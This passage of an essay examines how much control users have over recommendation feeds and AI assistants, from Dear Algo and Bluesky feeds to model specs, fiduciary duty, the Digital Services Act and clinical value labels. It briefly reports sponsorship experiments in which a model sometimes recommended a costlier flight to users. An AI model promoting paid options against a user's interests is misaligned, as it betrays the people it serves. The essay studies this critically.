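On Threads, a user can write a post that begins "Dear Algo" and names what she wants to see more or less of. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) says the request changes her feed for three days. The post has to be public, so a user who wants fewer posts about cancer for a while would have to let others see that request.

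Bluesky gives users the most control, because people outside the company can write the ranking rules. According to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), Skyfeed and Graze let people build feeds from topics, keywords, emotional signals and authors. Tens of thousands of these feeds are public, and some have tens of thousands of users.

| Service | Read | Correct | Override | Take elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
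| ChatGPT memory | A partial summary | Yes, but full deletion takes several steps | Yes, with an instruction or an unpersonalised chat | Chats as a file; memory by asking for a list |
| Claude memory | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an instruction | Yes, as text |
| Instagram's Your Algorithm | A summary of topics | Topics only | Only by skipping the post | By retyping the topics |
| YouTube's custom feed | Her own prompt, but not everything inferred from her history | The prompt | By returning to Home | By copying the prompt |
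| Dear Algo | Her own request | By posting again | By posting again, or waiting three days | By copying the request |
| Bluesky's outside feeds | Depends on the feed | Yes, if she builds her own | By switching feeds | Depends on the tool |

Most of these services make it easier to write a new preference than to see old ones. Text is the only form of preference that people can easily move to another company, whose model may interpret it differently.

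### Whether the controls change anything

The largest field test, Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), used data that 22,722 volunteers shared about the videos YouTube recommended to them. The researchers compared people whose feedback reached YouTube with a control group whose feedback did not. They found that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29 per cent, "Dislike" 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent.

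Of every 100 unwanted videos a viewer would otherwise have seen, she still saw 57 after using the most effective control and 89 after using the least effective. In a survey of 2,757 participants, 39.3 per cent felt that the controls had no effect on their recommendations, according to DataEthics.eu.

YouTube objected that the study ignored how its systems work. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, the company said its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, since that could create echo chambers. This is a fair defence of the channel button, which is only meant to block a channel, but a weaker one of "Not interested", which most people would expect to remove more than one video in nine.

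Newer research shows that behaviour can steer a feed. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, built a program that learned which interactions, such as likes, would make TikTok recommend more of a chosen topic and mood. It could identify nine topics, and in eight experiments it steered the recommendations towards particular topics and moods. But the program's only goal was to steer the feed, whereas people like videos for other reasons, and few would put sustained effort into liking them just to change their recommendations.

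In the interviews reported in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), one person finished a single long video and then had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to undo the effect. Another stopped using an app for a while and found fewer of the unwanted posts when he came back. Some people talked loudly about a topic near their phones, hoping the app would overhear.

The new plain-language controls have had far less independent testing. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" to her interests, and the next time she opened Reels, the first clip was labeled snowboarding but showed skiing. A proper test would repeat Mozilla's comparison, sending Instagram the requests of half the participants and discarding those of the other half.

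### Training a feed through behaviour

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study how much planning it takes for a user to retrain a feed. Each user has a deliberate side that decides whether to open an item and an impulsive side that determines how long she stays. In the model, the platform tries to maximise the time she spends.

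Suppose a feed can show gossip or lectures. Once the user opens an item, she spends ten minutes on gossip and five on a lecture, but a lecture is worth 10 units to her and gossip only 8. If she opens everything, the platform shows her gossip. To change that, she has to skip gossip more than half the time, so that she spends less than five minutes on it on average each time the platform offers it. She loses 8 units each time she skips it.

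The hardest case is one in which most other users prefer gossip, so the platform treats her as one of them until she shows otherwise. Let γ be the value she gives to the next item's reward relative to the current one. If she keeps opening gossip, she gets 8 units every time, worth 8/(1 − γ) in total. If she skips it once and the platform switches to lectures, she gets nothing now and 10 units each time afterwards, worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Skipping is better if γ is above 0.8. Shirali turns this into a condition on how far ahead she looks, which he measures as 1/(1 − γ):

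1/(1 − γ) > r_b / (r_b − r_a)

Here r_b is her reward from the content she really prefers and r_a is her reward from the tempting content. In the example, she has to look more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 items ahead, or more than 10 if gossip were worth 9 units. A user who looks less far ahead opens everything, and the platform in effect trains her. She therefore has to look furthest ahead when the tempting content is almost as good as the alternative, although she then also loses least by giving in. If enough users share her taste, their behaviour can lead the platform to offer lectures from the start, and the condition no longer applies.

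A button for showing disinterest makes this easier. Suppose pressing it takes her 1 unit of effort. She can press it and still open gossip just under half the time, so she gets about 4 − 1 = 3 units while she sends the signal, instead of nothing. She then has to look only 3.5 items ahead. If pressing it took 4 units of effort, the button wouldn't help, so a platform can weaken a control by making it tedious to use.

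Shirali applies the same reasoning to a chatbot that charges for each call. A student may benefit from a long conversation, while an engineer wants a quick answer and has to teach the chatbot to stop.

The model contains no data from real users. It assumes that people know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the platform knows how each type of user behaves. It still suggests why pressing "Not interested" may achieve little by itself. In the model, the platform switches to lectures because this user would otherwise skip most of the gossip. If someone presses the button but watches everything anyway, a platform that maximises viewing time has no reason to change.

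### What a control leaves with the company

Even when users can change their settings, the company chooses the default. Social Media Today argues that few people use manual controls, and that Meta would be unlikely to offer this much control if it expected many people to use it. It gives no usage figures, but if only 5 per cent of people changed their settings, the default would still determine the feed for the other 95 per cent.

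The company also chooses which options users get. Engadget's reporter tried to add "ads" to the list of things she wanted to see less of, and Instagram told her to try another topic. It accepted "sponsored content", but that doesn't show that it then displayed fewer adverts. Researchers also limit the choices. In the experiment behind *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), readers could move one slider for political stance and another for their interest in a topic, but they had no slider for requesting calmer articles from every side.

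Finally, the company decides how much a request counts. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* explains that the final ranking depends on how likely the user is to engage with each post, for example by liking or saving it. Suppose a political clip scores 0.9 for predicted engagement and a meditation video scores 0.5. A user asks for less politics and more meditation, and the company lets each request change a score by 0.1. The clip still ranks first, by 0.8 to 0.6, even though the company has taken her request into account as it promised on the settings page. A commercial term in the score could outweigh her request in the same way.

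YouTube says it is monitoring how custom feeds affect views, watch time and revenue, as any business would. The feature is experimental, and if people watch less after describing the feed they want, YouTube will have a financial reason to change or withdraw it.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution generally put the company before the operator and the operator before the user, but the Constitution gives users some protections that operators can't remove. Operators may restrict what Claude does but "cannot actively turn Claude against user interests". Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, and should give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should not manipulate users through false urgency or threats, or help an operator harm them by breaking consumer protection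 law.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, forbids the model to adopt certain goals of its own, including "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large institutions". This stops the model from selling things on its own initiative, but doesn't clearly stop it from promoting an airline because the developer told it to. OpenAI also promises users of its own consumer products that it will be open about the important rules behind the model's behaviour. It encourages developers to do the same but does not require it.

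Anthropic's wording protects users more firmly, though "interests" leaves much to interpretation. In the sponsorship experiments, Claude 4.5 Opus avoided recommending payday lenders but sometimes recommended the more expensive flight. That fits a rule that forbids harming users and allows ordinary promotion, but the experiments can't show that the document caused the behaviour.

Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, argue that such documents are too general for health care. A principle about wellbeing doesn't specify that a model should withhold reassurance when it would help an anxious person keep avoiding what she fears. They also worry about training, in which another model often judges which answers fit the document and a reward model then learns to imitate those judgements. A company's models may therefore largely be supervising one another.

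The companies check their own compliance, and outsiders can do little more than run experiments on the finished models. A company may retrain a model that breaks the rules or cut off access for an operator that does. The documents give users no rights they can enforce. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, and breaking a clear public promise might count as deception, but a company can also rewrite the promise.

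### A duty of loyalty

A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for another person, as a lawyer must for a client. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed extending a version of this duty to companies that hold people's data. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman worked out what the duty would require of software. The designer first studies the setting in which people will use the system, identifies whom the system serves and assesses what is in those people's best interests. The system must then be loyal to those interests and act with the care that the setting requires.

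For Ruth's hospital, the second step, naming whom the system serves, would matter most. Designers who named Ruth couldn't also have the system save the insurer money at her expense, but a system perfectly loyal to the hospital could still give her the wrong treatment. Benthall and Shekman see the approach as a remedy for the weakness of consent, since few people can understand a complex system well enough to agree to it meaningfully. Loyalty still requires somebody to judge Ruth's best interests, which is difficult because her preferences depend on what she knows and can change.

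Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the best-known objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Many large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If a more addictive feed would raise profits and harm users, a director who owed duties to shareholders and users couldn't be loyal to both. Balkin replied that a duty to users would be like any other law, such as pollution law, which directors can't break to please shareholders.

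Balkin is probably right about the legal conflict, but his reply doesn't address Khan and Pozen's practical argument. A company funded by advertising profits from holding people's attention. A duty strict enough to prevent that would forbid most of the business, while one mild enough to allow it would do little for users. The duty would suit a subscription service or a hospital better than an advertising platform.

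Courts would check compliance when users sued, and a statute could let a regulator sue as well. A company that broke the duty might have to pay damages or give up its profits from the breach. For most AI companies, this is still a proposal, but clinicians already have legal duties to their patients. The University of Minnesota's *Use of AI in Healthcare Decisions Could Violate Patient Rights* reports law professor Susan Wolf's argument that providers could violate patients' rights by using AI tools that favour overriding their preferences. Ruth's best legal claim may therefore be against the hospital that used the software rather than the company that built it.

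### The Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to explain in plain language the main parameters their recommendation systems use to determine what people see, and why some count more than others. If a platform offers several ranking options, users must be able to switch between them easily at any time. Article 38 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

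Neither Article 27 nor Article 38 requires a company to follow a user's stated preferences. Article 27 lets her read a general description of how content is ranked, but not her own record. Article 38 lets her opt out of recommendations based on her profile, but doesn't give her a better profile. The usual alternative is a chronological or popularity-based feed, which removes the engagement prediction along with anything useful the system had learned about her.

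The European Commission checks whether the largest platforms comply, with help from independent auditors whom the platforms must hire every year. National regulators supervise the rest. Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Users and campaign groups can also go to court. Meta offered a feed without profiling, as the law required, but Facebook and Instagram kept switching people who chose it back to the personalised default. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to preserve users' choice or face a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

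The Act covers feeds and search results. It does nothing for Ruth when a hospital's own software recommends treatment A.

### Labels and approval for medical systems

*The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (Goldberg et al., 2026) proposes a "Values In the Model" label for clinical software. Developers would fill in part of the label, stating, for instance, whether they had trained the system to recommend more procedures. The rest would come from testing the system on a large library of cases in which values conflict and comparing its choices with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and others.

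One of their cases concerns a young woman hospitalised with heart complications from anorexia who refuses food supplements. Among clinicians, 47 per cent emphasised her autonomy and 53 per cent emphasised preventing imminent harm. Fourteen language models also gave differing answers on whether to place a feeding tube against her will. A hospital could learn from a label whether a model's answers tend to match those of the insurers or the patients in the comparison group, but not which answer is right.

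Basu wrote in March 2026 that no data yet existed to fill in such a label, and his own pilot was small. The label would also have to describe the product a hospital actually uses, since prompts and updates can change a model's priorities. Goldberg and colleagues recognise part of this problem and want to log what systems do in practice and refresh the test cases regularly, because developers may end up training models on them.

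A label would be voluntary for now. Nobody has the job of checking labels, and a false one would have consequences only under general rules, such as those against misleading customers. A hospital could change that by refusing to buy unlabelled software and writing the label's claims into its contract.

Williams and colleagues propose that health regulators, before approving a product, ask for evidence that its stated values, training and monitoring are together consistent with safe and beneficial results. They call this "alignment plausibility", by analogy with the biological explanation developers give for why a new medical product should work. Their main concern is mental health support, where harm such as dependence on a chatbot can build up over months without any single dangerous reply.

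This proposal has a more obvious penalty, because a regulator can keep a medical device off the market. Australia's regulator has already said that general-purpose AI systems used for a medical purpose may count as medical devices. According to Williams and colleagues, developers can either prevent that use or show that it is safe. However, a regulator approves a product for everyone. It could require the software to ask for Ruth's rating and use it, but it couldn't check every recommendation against her record.

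### Agents on the user's side

Another approach is to leave the company's system alone and give the person software of her own. It would hold her preferences, read what the company's system offers, and filter or question it for her. *Compass* (2026) describes a research tool that does this for videos, matching each one to the user's "See More" and "Avoid" lists. When a video is a borderline match, the tool asks her whether she wants more like it. When she dislikes a video, the tool may suggest a new entry for her list. People can correct their preferences while they watch, without predicting everything on a settings page. In one group of entries, about politics and conflict, seven were things to avoid and two were things to see more of.

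When shopping, a user's agent could always ask for a neutral comparison table, a request that reduced sponsored recommendations in the flight experiments. It could then check the answer against other websites and weigh price and comfort by the user's own priorities.

The agent's maker may also take commissions or train the agent to keep Ruth using it. She would need the same four powers over the agent's record as over any other record. The safest agent is an open program on her own computer, because independent experts can inspect the code and no company sees her data. If she found out that a commercial agent had cheated her, she could switch to another or bring an ordinary claim under contract or consumer law.

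Agents also need access to the platforms they act on. Bluesky provides the technical connections that outsiders need to build feeds, but other companies can refuse. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon has legitimate concerns about security and about software that doesn't identify itself, but it also has a commercial interest in customers seeing its adverts. Requiring large platforms to admit agents that identify themselves and act with a user's permission would make the approach much more practical.

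Ruth's agent would face a simpler obstacle at the hospital, whose software would not be required to use the agent's output. The agent could store her rating of 0.5 and the wedding date, and work out that she should ask about treatment B, but Ruth would have to take its notes to her doctor herself.
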